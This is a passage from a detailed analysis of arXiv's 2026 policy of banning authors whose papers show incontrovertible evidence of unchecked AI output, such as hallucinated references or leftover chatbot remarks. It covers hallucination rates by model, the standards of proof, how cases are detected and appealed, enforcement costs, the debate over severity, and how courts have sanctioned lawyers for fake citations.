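| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
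| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser uses the stricter threshold for the main result, a range from 11.4% to 56.8%. The looser threshold is probably more accurate, because 71 of 75 checked references that scored between 65 and 79 were real papers, which the model had presumably cited a little inaccurately. On that basis, the models invented roughly between a tenth and a quarter of their references. *GhostCite* tested 13 models across 40 research fields and reports much higher rates for some models, with a range from 14% to 95%.

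All ten models also did worse when Naser asked for recent papers than for classic ones. They did worst in structural engineering and best in AI research, whose papers are mostly free online. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the models offered any. An author who writes a paper and then asks a chatbot for recent sources to support it is therefore using the tool in one of the riskiest ways.

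Even a model that invents one reference in ten does far worse than the papers on arXiv, where about one reference in 256 is invented. Most references in those papers presumably didn't come from a model, came from one that had searched the web, or were checked by an author. If authors never checked, taking only about 4% of their references from a model that invents one in ten would produce the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. Some authors evidently don't check. In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, 41.5% said they copied references in BibTeX, the format that LaTeX uses, without verifying them. Those references didn't necessarily come from a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can also pick up a hallucinated reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They therefore argued, some months before arXiv announced its ban, that such a reference alone should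 not lead to an immediate penalty.

Better models may cite fewer wholly invented papers. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one, although its references still had extra words in their titles, wrong authors and identifiers that did not work. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds in Naser's test. If models shift from inventing papers to garbling references to real ones, an audit that searches only for titles will show an improvement even if authors check no more than before. Garbled references would also give arXiv weaker evidence against an author.

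## What the rule says and what counts as proof

arXiv's penalty for unchecked AI output became public in five short posts, which Dietterich (2026) published as a single thread on X. They move from a duty that applies to every author to a penalty that applies to very few.

### The five posts

Dietterich opens the thread by saying that, under arXiv's Code of Conduct, everyone who signs a paper as an author takes full responsibility for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". An author can't blame a false sentence on ChatGPT or on the colleague who pasted it in.

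Dietterich then lists the problems language models can produce: inappropriate language, plagiarism, bias, errors, mistakes, incorrect references and misleading content. Authors are responsible if any of these end up in their paper. The list covers nearly every fault a paper can have, and Dietterich does not attach a penalty to it.

The third post sets a much narrower condition for the penalty. The paper must contain "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". In that case, Dietterich writes, "we can't trust anything in the paper". An error alone is not enough. If a language model drops a minus sign from an equation and the author reads the derivation twice without noticing, the author is responsible for the mistake, but the missing sign doesn't prove that nobody read the page.

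The fourth post gives the penalty, which is a one-year ban, after which papers must pass peer review before they can be submitted to arXiv. The last post's examples of incontrovertible evidence are hallucinated references and what Dietterich calls meta-comments, which are remarks from a language model to its user that the authors forgot to delete. One meta-comment is an introduction to a 200-word summary, with a question about whether the user would like any changes. The other is a note that the data in a table is only illustrative, with an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments".

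Dietterich does not define "incontrovertible". In ordinary English it means that nobody could reasonably dispute the evidence, so a strong suspicion would not be enough. He told 404 Media by email that arXiv applies the penalty only when the evidence meets that standard, according to a summary on Slashdot (2026). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". This is probably just looser wording, because the magazine also lists leftover chatbot remarks among the examples. Read literally, it would exclude the offer to change a summary, which isn't a hallucination.

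In neither version do the authors have to have meant to deceive anyone. Carelessness is enough.

### Reports of a ban on AI writing

Several early reports made the rule sound much broader. 404 Media described a ban on authors who submit "obviously AI-generated work". Ars Technica (2026) reported that any inappropriate AI-produced content would lead to a ban. Times Higher Education applied the standard of proof to the long list of faults. Under that version, incontrovertible evidence of a "mistake" or "biased content" would be enough, and the author who missed the minus sign would be banned for a year.

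The thread format may have added to the confusion. When somebody copied the thread about a day later, the opening post had about 623,000 views but the post with the standard of proof had about 97,000, so many people who heard about the rule had probably never seen its main condition.

The Next Web and Research Information correctly reported that arXiv still allows AI tools. Authors can have a language model draft an entire paper without risking this ban, provided they check the result. Moderators may still decline the paper because it is thin or unoriginal. arXiv uses detection software to choose papers for closer scrutiny, but a high score suggests only that a machine wrote the text and doesn't show whether anyone checked it.

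### An old duty with a new penalty

arXiv adopted its policy on generative AI on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. UKSG (2023) reprinted the text, which has three parts.

Authors must report any significant use of sophisticated tools, including AI that generates text, following their field's usual standards for describing methods. The policy does not define "significant". A sociologist who has a language model sort 10,000 interview answers into categories would clearly need to report it, while one who has it correct some commas probably would not. In an October 2026 statement that Gault quoted, arXiv summarised the policy more strictly, saying that authors may use AI "as long as it is disclosed", but the full policy still limits the requirement to "significant" use.

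Authors also take full responsibility for the paper's contents. Dietterich's first two posts repeat this part almost word for word. The only fault on the list that was missing in 2023 is "biased content".

Finally, authors may not list an AI tool as a co-author. arXiv reasoned that a computer program cannot agree to the site's terms and conditions or take responsibility for a paper, which leaves that responsibility with the people who sign it.

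The sentence that Dietterich attributes to the Code of Conduct therefore comes from the AI policy. The Code, at least in the version from arXiv's years at Cornell, does not mention AI. It requires people to represent their work honestly, be accountable for their decisions and follow arXiv's policies, which include the one on AI. It provides for "a warning or suspension" if they don't comply. Under its moderation rules, arXiv can also restrict some authors to submitting work that conventional journals have already published. So both parts of the new penalty have a counterpart in arXiv's general rules.

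Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv already had penalties but had not standardised them for the misuse of AI. *CERN Courier* also describes the change as enforcement rather than a new rule. FlowingData, a statistics and data visualisation blog, wrongly reported that arXiv was updating its Code of Conduct, since Dietterich wrote only that arXiv had "recently clarified" its penalties.

The duty dates from 2023 at the latest. Under the Code alone, an author whose paper had a hallucinated reference might have received a warning or a suspension of no stated length. Since May 2026, a first proven case has carried a set penalty.

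arXiv has not made this easy to find out. In November 2026 its moderation page still contained the AI policy, including the sentence on responsibility, but neither the one-year ban nor the standard of proof. The page wasn't simply out of date, because it already included the cap on submissions that arXiv introduced in October. The Code mentions suspension without giving a length or a standard of proof.

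FlowingData suggested at the time that arXiv should put the rule on its own website. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that the thread was not a formal arXiv page, but advised researchers to treat the rule as real because Dietterich had also explained it to *Nature*. Ars Technica had asked arXiv's leadership to confirm the rule but had not received a reply when it published its report on 15 May. Sigurðsson's comments to CERN Courier in July confirmed that the rule was official. Still, an author who reads the moderation page and the Code before submitting will learn about the duty but not the penalty for neglecting it. Without a fuller text, it is also harder to judge cases that Dietterich's examples don't cover.

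### Which errors meet the standard

Dietterich's examples settle three common cases. The rest of this table is inference from the wording of the posts and the AI policy.

| What the paper contains | Grounds for the ban? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to a paper that does not exist | Yes | Dietterich's example |
| A leftover chatbot remark | Yes | Dietterich's example |
| Placeholder data with the model's note to replace it | Yes | Dietterich's example |
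| Placeholder data without the note | Not on its own | Inference |
| A real paper with the wrong year or journal | No | Inference |
| A real title with invented authors | Unclear | Inference |
| A real paper cited for a claim it does not make | Probably not | Inference |
| A slip the author made without AI | No | Inference |
| Accurate AI text that the authors did not report | No, but it may break the reporting rule | Inference |

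With placeholder data, only the note counts as proof. An author who deletes the note and keeps the invented numbers has done something much worse, but the table then looks like any other. arXiv can decline a paper for falsified data if someone discovers it. The Next Web similarly argues that the rule will catch authors who haven't read their own papers, but not those who use a language model to fabricate data convincingly.

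A wrong year or journal is weak evidence because it has many innocent causes. Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two search tools that use AI to find real papers, and ran them through a reference checker. The checker matched 93 with high confidence, though 14 of these had small errors, mostly in the year or place of publication. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier or a title from a different version of the paper. The test was small and informal, but it shows how a careful author could end up with several wrong details and no invented papers.

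A reference that lists invented authors for a real paper is harder to judge. Russinovich and colleagues count such references as hallucinated, but they don't count errors in the year, the venue or the spelling of a name. That distinction seems sensible, since few people would mistype a whole list of names into a different one. But the cited paper exists, and the person citing it may have read it. Dietterich's posts don't settle whether such a reference counts as hallucinated.

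Citing a real paper for something it doesn't show can mislead readers more than an invented reference does, because readers who look the paper up will find it and may assume it supports the claim. Tay points out that matching references against a database cannot catch this kind of error. But researchers also misread papers without AI, so a false description rarely proves that nobody checked a model's output, unless a chatbot's remark is still attached to it.

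The rule concerns the results of "LLM generation", so it doesn't cover purely human mistakes, but the two can be hard to tell apart. An author may have copied a hallucinated reference from someone else's bibliography without using a chatbot. A language model probably produced that reference, and the author certainly didn't check it, but Dietterich doesn't specify whose use of the model counts. He also writes of hallucinated references in the plural but gives no minimum. One may be enough, since the argument behind the penalty requires only one proven failure to check.

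Somebody first has to establish that the cited paper doesn't exist, and software cannot yet do that reliably. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were bad. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. Even with the most accurate tool, only about half the flagged references were bad.

The results would be far worse on ordinary papers, which contain fewer bad references. If the tools made errors at the same rates on arXiv, where about one reference in 256 is hallucinated, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. *Testing Our Foundations* found that most of the suspicious references it examined were mismatched database records, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. A flag is therefore a reason to search for the cited paper by hand, but it falls well short of incontrovertible evidence.

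### From one error to distrust of the whole paper

Dietterich's reason for the penalty is that if the authors demonstrably didn't check the AI output, nothing in the paper can be trusted. His implied reasoning is that arXiv has no referees, so readers rely on authors to have checked their own work. A hallucinated reference or a leftover remark from the AI shows that the authors skipped at least one check. Readers can't tell what else the authors skipped, so they have no good reason to take any part of the paper on the authors' word.

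The argument assumes that people who are careless in one place tend to be careless elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to test. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references are especially common in papers whose prose shows signs of AI-assisted writing, so a paper that contains one is more likely than most to contain other AI output, which the authors may not have checked either. But they also found that moderators catch only a fraction of these references and accept the papers containing the rest. Because moderators miss a great deal, acceptance doesn't prove that those papers were sound, but it doesn't come close to showing that they were worthless either.

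Publishers sometimes reason as Dietterich does. Tay cites a case from Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, in which Springer Nature retracted a book on machine learning. The publisher could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references and was no longer confident that the book was reliable. That conclusion is reasonable when more than half the references are doubtful, but one bad reference in forty is much weaker evidence.

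ACL gives a different reason for its own policy of rejecting such papers. Its organisers treat a citation as a formal statement about how two works are related, and argue that a fabricated one compromises "the integrity of the entire document". This argument applies however careful the authors were elsewhere. But it is hard to see how a false citation in an introduction could damage a theorem that the authors prove in full later.

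The NeurIPS board took a more lenient view in January 2026, after GPTZero scanned the conference's papers, telling Fortune (2026) that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. In that case the author may have read the right paper, and the unchecked output may be limited to one clerical task. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled post on a Columbia University statistics blog, asked in response to the NeurIPS case what a single hallucinated reference shows about the quality of the rest of the paper.

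Some researchers go further than the board. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, another blog post, quotes a colleague who considers such references "very much typos" that do not substantively change a paper's conclusions. The post takes this as evidence that many citations are perfunctory. That may be true of the fifth citation in a list of related work, but not of a citation that supports a premise the paper depends on. A reader can also usually find the right source despite a typo, but not if the source never existed.

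A better objection is that failing to check references is common. Many of the researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* admitted to it. Most of them presumably never cite a paper that doesn't exist. Those who do may be no more careless than the rest, just unluckier, in which case the hallucinated reference is weak evidence about how they ran their experiments.

Leftover chatbot remarks are stronger evidence than errors in the bibliography. Many honest authors never reread their bibliography, but they do read the body of the paper, and anyone who had read the passage would have deleted a chatbot's offer to revise it. The note about illustrative data is even more damaging because it concerns the results. If the numbers in the main table are placeholders, they can't support the paper's conclusions.

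Evidence of carelessness also weakens a laboratory study much more than a mathematical proof. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, regardless of who wrote it or how bad the bibliography is, but a reader of a laboratory study can't easily repeat the experiment and has to trust that the authors did what they describe.

"Anything" is therefore too strong, at least for a single hallucinated reference. A claim that is easier to defend is that moderators and readers should no longer take unverified parts of the paper on trust. That is enough to justify declining the paper, because moderators don't have time to verify it themselves. But the ban also covers everything else the authors might post that year, including papers they have checked carefully. To justify that, arXiv would need to argue that this kind of carelessness is a habit, or that the threat of a ban will make other authors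 check their work. Dietterich made neither argument in the thread.

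## How a case is found, decided and appealed

Before arXiv imposes a ban, a moderator must document the problem and the section chair must confirm it, Dietterich told 404 Media in an email that Slashdot quotes. A single offence is enough for a ban, and authors can appeal. The process depends on someone noticing the paper among the roughly 40,000 that arXiv now receives each month.

### What a detector's flag means

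Dietterich called the software that picks out papers for scrutiny "a standard LLM detection algorithm" in a reply on the thread. Neither he nor Sigurðsson publicly named the program or gave the score that triggers a closer look, so authors can't test their own papers against it.

Detectors of this kind compare a text's wording with samples of human and machine writing. Zhao and colleagues used one of them, Pangram, in their audit. Their supplement calls such detection "inherently imperfect", so they cross-checked it with a second method, which estimates how much of a whole collection comes from language models. In simplified form, it treats the frequency of a word as a mixture:

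observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human writing + α × frequency in machine writing

Here α is the share of texts that a language model wrote or altered. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts, 11% of machine-written ones and 3% of this month's abstracts. Then α is 20%. Out of 1,000 of this month's abstracts, 30 contain the word, of which 22 are machine-written and eight are human-written. The real method uses many words at once, which makes the estimate of α much better, but α describes the whole collection and doesn't identify which authors used a model.

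A program that scores individual papers can identify AI-generated text better than a search for a single word can, though it will still make some mistakes. Even a perfect detector would show only that a language model produced the text, which arXiv allows, and the author may have checked every line. A paper that someone wrote by hand could also get a low score even if it included ten references pasted in from a chatbot.

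The flag is still useful because hallucinated references are more common in papers with more AI writing. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 1,000 papers contain one, and that the detector flags 300 papers, including 48 of those 80. A moderator who checks only the flagged papers will find a hallucinated reference in 16% of them, twice the average rate. But 252 of the flagged papers have none, and the moderator will miss 32 papers that do. arXiv can therefore sensibly use a detector to choose which papers to check, but not to decide whom to ban.

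### The moderator's evidence and the chair's confirmation

A leftover chatbot remark is easy to document because the moderator only has to copy the passage and note the page. A hallucinated reference takes longer because the moderator has to show that the cited work doesn't exist. A careful moderator would search for the title, follow any identifier, and check the cited volume and pages. Finding a different article there is strong evidence, but a failed search proves much less if the journal is obscure and has no online archive.

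Some real papers are hard to find. When Zhao and colleagues examined unmatched references in biomedical papers, they found citations to work in non-English journals, sometimes with the title translated into English. A Brazilian author who cites a Portuguese article under an English title could easily look guilty to a moderator who searches only for the English words. Tay's small test of a reference checker also showed that a suspicious record can belong to a real work.

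The section chair's confirmation is a safeguard against a hasty or hostile moderator. Its strength depends on whether the chair repeats the search or just reads the moderator's notes, and Dietterich doesn't specify which in his email. A chair who starts with the moderator's claim that a reference is fake may not look very hard for the cited paper.

arXiv handles these cases in private. Moderators treat submissions as confidential, so if they stop a paper before it appears, outsiders see neither the paper nor the evidence against it. This protects authors who turn out to be innocent, but it also prevents anyone outside arXiv from checking whether the evidence was incontrovertible.

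### Complaints about posted papers

According to CERN Courier, readers can report a paper that moderators missed by submitting a Code of Conduct complaint. arXiv has an online form for this. Readers may spot errors that moderators don't, because they may read the whole paper, and a specialist may recognise at once that a colleague never wrote an article listed in the bibliography.

A question from Dietterich suggests that an ordinary complaint may not lead to a penalty case. Tuğrulcan Elmas, who replied to the thread, had complained months earlier about an AI paper with hallucinated references, which Elmas believed was using a popular keyword to collect citations. Elmas sarcastically called arXiv's response "brilliant", and Dietterich asked whether Elmas had filed a Code of Conduct complaint.

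A complaint can lead to a result that readers can see, unlike a case that starts with an unposted submission. arXiv may withdraw a paper that breaks its policies or describe the concern in the comments field on the paper's page. Neither action shows whether arXiv also banned the authors.

### The notice and the appeal

arXiv's moderation and appeals pages don't describe the notice that a banned author receives. To be of any use in an appeal, it would have to identify the reference or passage at issue. An author told only that a paper "contains hallucinated references" would have to guess which of forty entries the moderator meant. For ordinary moderation decisions, arXiv doesn't give detailed feedback. That is understandable when a moderator finds a paper dull, but much harder to defend when the penalty lasts a year and depends on a specific fact.

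Dietterich has said that authors can appeal a ban, and Ha (2026) repeated this in a report for the technology site TechCrunch. arXiv's help page *Appealing a moderation decision* covers only decisions to decline a paper or put it in a particular category, and doesn't mention bans. If arXiv handles ban appeals the same way, the author writes to the user support portal, explains why the decision was wrong and includes any earlier correspondence. Staff send the appeal to an appellate moderator, who reconsiders the case. Most appeals take less than two weeks, and authors can ask for an update after four.

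The best evidence against a finding of hallucination is a copy of the cited paper. The Brazilian author could send a scan of the Portuguese article and would presumably win. An author who studies chatbots could point out that the supposed leftover remark is a quotation from an experiment. It would be much harder to appeal by blaming a co-author for the false reference, because arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper.

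If an appeal fails, arXiv's ordinary procedure doesn't allow another, and arXiv won't discuss the reasons. An author with an unusual case can ask the section chair to consider it, but in a ban case the chair has already confirmed the penalty. *Nature* reported that arXiv's moderators would consider appeals, which could mean that a moderator has to overrule the chair. arXiv's published procedure doesn't provide for an appeal to someone from another section, which would be more independent.

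Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner, welcomed the ban in Times Higher Education and mentioned the right to appeal. She expects the ban to affect mainly paper mills. The appeal matters a great deal to a legitimate author who is falsely accused, and arXiv should at least publish who decides it.

### Selective enforcement

Justin Angel, who also replied to the thread, predicted that arXiv would apply the rule according to "institutional privilege and personal notoriety" and end up silencing people without connections, but hoped to be wrong. Dietterich agreed that both the detection software and the moderators could be biased, and said that arXiv would love to work with researchers to study these biases.

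The requirement for incontrovertible evidence partly answers Angel's objection. Whether a cited paper exists doesn't depend on who cited it, so a prejudiced moderator can't easily invent a case against an unknown researcher. But the requirement doesn't affect which papers moderators check. Sigurðsson has said that new authors get more attention in ordinary screening, which could also affect who gets caught. Suppose 100 newcomers and 100 established authors each submit a paper with a hallucinated reference, and moderators check the references of 40 newcomers but only 10 established authors. arXiv would then ban four times as many newcomers as established authors, though the evidence would justify every ban.

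The software could add to any such imbalance, because researchers who write in a second language have more reason to use a model to rewrite their English. That would raise their papers' scores and send more of the papers for scrutiny.

A higher number of bans among newcomers wouldn't prove bias, though, because newcomers would receive more bans per paper even if arXiv checked everyone equally. Among last-named authors on arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues found that those who cited hallucinated work had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and about a third had published nothing.

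For a fair test, researchers would take a random sample of submissions and check all the references by hand, without knowing the authors' names or the detector's scores. They would then take the papers with confirmed hallucinated references and compare the ban rates of newcomers and established authors. This would require arXiv's confidential records. arXiv has shared such material with Zhao's team, but that team included arXiv's founder. Angel's prediction is plausible, but it will remain untested until outside researchers get similar access.

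### Too many cases to judge

Reese Richardson, the Northwestern researcher, doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule on this scale. He told Times Higher Education that thousands of papers with hallucinated references reach arXiv every year, and that staff would have to judge each case and respond to appeals. He expects this to be "quite onerous" even if arXiv pursues only a small fraction of the cases. If arXiv enforces the rule selectively to save time, authors who don't check their references will have little reason to start.

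A rough calculation shows how much work full enforcement would take. The first figure comes from the audit, and the rest depend on assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated references posted to arXiv per year | 40,000 | Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 3,353 for August 2025, times 12 |
| Hallucinated references per affected paper | 2 | Assumption; earlier studies found averages from 1.4 to 3.3 |
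| Cases per year | 20,000 | 40,000 divided by 2 |
| Moderator's time per case | 30 minutes | Assumption |
| Section chair's time per case | 15 minutes | Assumption |
| Staff time per case | 15 minutes | Assumption |
| Appeals | One case in five, two hours each | Assumption |
| Total work per year | 28,000 hours | 20,000 cases at an average of 1.4 hours |

That is a full year's work for about 16 people, and arXiv has a staff of nearly thirty. The total leaves out papers that moderators reject anyway and the time they spend on suspicious papers that turn out to be fine. It also uses the rate from August 2025. There are probably more cases now, because Times Higher Education's count for October 2026 is about 60% higher than arXiv's submission count for September 2025.

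Nearly 300 moderators could share their part of the work, but the section chairs can't spread theirs as easily. Dietterich told *Nature* that computer science accounts for about half of arXiv's papers. If it also accounts for half the cases, its chair would have 10,000 a year to confirm. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, well over a full-time job. Computer science's share of the cases is probably higher than half, because it has more hallucinated references than physics or mathematics.

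So Richardson is right that arXiv can't punish everyone. Whether rare punishment can still deter people depends on the odds:

chance of a ban = chance that someone finds the error × chance that arXiv then pursues the case

Suppose someone notices the problem in one affected paper in five, and arXiv pursues a quarter of those cases. That would be 1,000 cases a year, taking 1,400 hours, which is less than one full-time job. An affected paper would have a 5% chance of leading to a ban. One in five is probably too high, because only about a fifth of hallucinated references are in papers that moderators reject. Moderators usually reject those papers for other reasons and may never notice the references.

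A 5% chance of a one-year ban means an expected loss of about 18 days, while checking forty references at two minutes each takes 80 minutes. For a researcher who posts regularly, checking is worthwhile even if the chance of a ban is much lower, provided the researcher has heard of the rule and takes a small risk seriously. Someone who posts ten papers, each with a 5% chance of leading to a ban, has a 40% chance of being banned (1 − 0.95^10), if the risks are independent.

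The ban is less of a deterrent for people who need only one paper. A paper mill can put different clients' names on each paper, so each client takes the 5% risk once. A student who wants one preprint for a job application may not care about losing access afterwards.

Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv was publicising its penalties to deter careless use of AI, so he evidently expects the announcement itself to have some effect. A few bans could also prevent many bad papers if most of them come from a few people. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who runs the Center for Open Science, told the magazine that he had informal evidence of this for AI slop in general. Hallucinated references are more widely spread. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references were unmatched had risen by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth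 were unmatched had risen by 3.6. Banning the worst offenders would therefore remove a lot of slop but leave most of the hallucinated references.

### Bans since May 2026

arXiv does not seem to have published the number of authors it has banned, how many appealed or how many appeals succeeded. Press coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to give a figure or name a banned author either.

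There are some signs that arXiv has used the penalty. 澎湃新闻, summarizing a *Nature* article in October, reported that in May arXiv had banned a group of authors whose papers contained hallucinated references. If accurate, this is the only report of bans under the rule. But the sentence appears in a list of arXiv's policy changes and may be a loose description of the announcement. Gault, listing the same changes that month, wrote only that arXiv had said it would ban people. Still, hallucinated references are so common that it would be surprising if arXiv had found no cases since May.

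Submissions have kept growing since May 2026, but that doesn't show whether the threat of a ban works, because authors might be posting more papers and checking them better. Finding out would require comparing the rate of hallucinated references before and after May, and the data in both large audits end before then.

arXiv could publish totals for each subject section without naming anyone. This would help outsiders to judge whether enforcement is fair, and it might make the threat more credible. It could also have the opposite effect, if the total turned out to be twelve.

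### Screening tools that go out of date

Better software could reduce the work per case, but arXiv has trouble keeping it current. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools, but that it is hard to test them and build them into a system that runs every day, especially given their "short useful lifetime". The tools go out of date because AI models change and authors adapt to whatever arXiv does.

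The second detection method in Zhao's study shows how this happens. Its sample of machine writing came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by the end of the study. Newer models write differently, so the sample becomes less representative each year. Authors can also adapt much faster than arXiv can test a program. If arXiv searched for the phrase "would you like me to make any changes", a paper mill could delete it from every manuscript in an afternoon. Checking references stays useful for longer, because a false reference is false whichever model produced it.

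In October 2026, Dietterich said that arXiv was testing some screening methods based on language models but was still far from using them, according to 澎湃新闻. Boboris described that month's cap on submissions as a stopgap to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools. For now, Dietterich told Gault, volunteer moderators remain the "heart" of the process for detecting poor papers.

If a screening tool found most of the hallucinated references that moderators now miss, it would save them hours of searching but send thousands more cases to the section chairs. arXiv would then have to let other people confirm bans, or choose which proven cases to pursue.

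## The penalty and which authors bear it

For the first year, the author can't post anything to arXiv. After that, the author can post a paper only once a reputable journal or conference has accepted it. Normal access doesn't return automatically, but Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the author can "request reinstatement" when the year is up.

During the ban, even an accepted paper can't go on arXiv, so colleagues who read only arXiv may miss it. The peer-review-first requirement delays a paper's posting on arXiv by months. The author loses the early date that supports a claim to an idea, and the comments that colleagues might have sent before peer review. Under either part of the penalty, the author can still do research, submit to journals, put manuscripts on a personal website or use another preprint server that takes the subject.

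### How long the restriction lasts

In May the peer-review-first requirement looked permanent. Dietterich applied it to "subsequent arXiv submissions" and gave no end date or exceptions. Nature described it the same way after interviewing him, and other early reports called it permanent. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026), unusually, read it as a kind of "probation" that would cover only an author's next few papers.

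Sigurðsson's account in July was much closer to that reading. He said arXiv will ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and that typically "there is no further restraint" after three such papers.

The limit of three papers is compatible with the May posts, because Dietterich never wrote that the requirement would last forever. But Dietterich applied the requirement to everyone, while Sigurðsson applies it only to some. The July account is probably the better guide to what arXiv does, because it is later, more detailed, and from the person responsible for all the subject areas. Still, "typically" allows for exceptions, and Sigurðsson didn't specify which offences lead to the requirement. An author who submitted ten fabricated papers might have to get more than three accepted.

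### A doctoral student banned in June 2026

Suppose arXiv bans a doctoral student on 15 June 2026 and reinstates the student on request a year later. The student finishes a paper every six months, starting in September 2026, and each is accepted six months after it is finished. The table shows the month each paper could appear on arXiv.

| Paper finished | Paper accepted | Permanent requirement | Requirement ends after three papers | No requirement after the ban |
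|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| March 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| September 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2028 | September 2027 |
| March 2028 | September 2028 | September 2028 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| September 2028 | March 2029 | March 2029 | September 2028 | September 2028 |

If the requirement ends after three papers, the student is free of it in March 2028, 21 months after the ban began. Until then, both readings have the same effect: a student who applies for jobs in the autumn of 2027 would have two papers on arXiv and a third that employers can't see there. After March 2028, a permanent requirement would still delay every paper by six months for the rest of the student's career.

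These assumptions are optimistic, because good conferences reject most of what they receive. If each paper is rejected once and needs another six months, the student's third acceptance comes in September 2028, 27 months after the ban began. A mathematician who finishes one paper a year, starting in December 2026, and waits 18 months for a journal to accept each one wouldn't have three acceptances until June 2030. The penalty would then last about twice as long for the mathematician as for the student, for the same offense.

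### The dispute over severity

The economist Joy Buchanan, on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, called the penalty "essentially a ban for life" from using arXiv for preprints. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning researcher, made the same argument. Buchanan reports that researchers discussing the rule online had seemed happy with a one-year ban, but some became nervous when they heard this argument. The blogger luispedro, who has worked in computer science and the life sciences, objected that requiring peer review first contradicts the concept of a preprint.

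The critics were right about what the May posts implied. A researcher who could post only papers that a journal had already accepted would lose arXiv's main service, which is sharing work before acceptance. Sigurðsson's July account makes the objection much weaker, at least for researchers who publish regularly. The objection remains stronger for amateurs and people who leave academia after one paper, since they may never get three papers accepted.

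Buchanan also worried about accidentally letting an error through. Sigurðsson replied publicly that people outside arXiv don't see the papers it refuses, and that "some of it is really really egregious". Sigurðsson wrote that the extra consequences are largely meant to "throttle that stuff so n00bs and bad actors don't trash us trying repeatedly" ("n00bs" is slang for beginners).

This is a good reason to penalise people who keep sending in junk. It is a weaker reason to ban someone for a first offence, and some critics proposed a two-strike rule instead. That would protect authors who make one mistake, but it would let most careless authors escape. At the 5% risk per paper assumed earlier, someone who posts ten papers with hallucinated references has a 40% chance of getting caught at least once, but only a 9% chance of getting caught twice. A two-strike rule would therefore be little threat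 while arXiv catches so few cases, though it would make more sense if arXiv could find most offenders.

Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, collected opinions on the same dispute for Times Higher Education. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit, which merits a ticket and not "the death penalty". Miller pointed out that economics papers pass back and forth between several co-authors, which can introduce errors. The rule seems to require every co-author, including some whose time is worth thousands of dollars an hour, to check every citation.

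In practice, one author can check the reference list for everyone, which is little work for a paper that took months. Miller also argued that hallucinated references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real paper for something it doesn't show is much worse. The second claim is plausible. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that moderators and journals miss about four-fifths of hallucinated references, which they wouldn't if the references were obviously wrong.

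Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected hallucinated references in education journals, considers a year's ban "lenient, if anything," because he thinks such references show that authors are citing work they haven't read. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, thinks the article should also be retracted, even when the authors made an honest mistake, because readers can no longer trust it. Sholto David, a research integrity investigator, finds arXiv's policy reasonable "at first glance" but worries that tougher sanctions in general could penalize people unfairly, especially students.

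A one-year ban seems defensible when authors plainly never read their own paper, but it is hard to justify for one bad reference in an otherwise careful paper, particularly if delays to three more papers follow. Sigurðsson said that the second part of the penalty depends on the reason for the suspension, which suggests that arXiv does distinguish between such cases, but Dietterich's posts set the same one-year ban for both.

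### What courts and publishers do about the same fault

Courts have dealt with many lawyers who cited cases that don't exist, and they usually explain their penalties in public. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers in an immigration case for briefs with nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that each lawyer had to pay $2,500, lost the right to practise in that court for six months, and must disclose any use of AI in filings for two years. The judges especially criticised the lawyers because they afterwards "knowingly or recklessly made false statements" to the court.

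Dishonesty was also a major factor in two other cases. Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November 2026 for lying about four hallucinated cases and for other violations, including neglect of clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A Canadian tribunal temporarily suspended a lawyer who had lied about using ChatGPT. Mach's *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license* (2026) reports that this may be the first Canadian suspension based partly on a lawyer's use of AI. Repeated failure to check AI-assisted submissions can also lead to a ban, as Dino's *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (2026) describes.

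Other courts have imposed only fines, sometimes large ones. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports on two Tennessee lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed double costs and the other side's full legal fees for the appeal. The court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations, a finding arXiv would have to make before imposing its ban.

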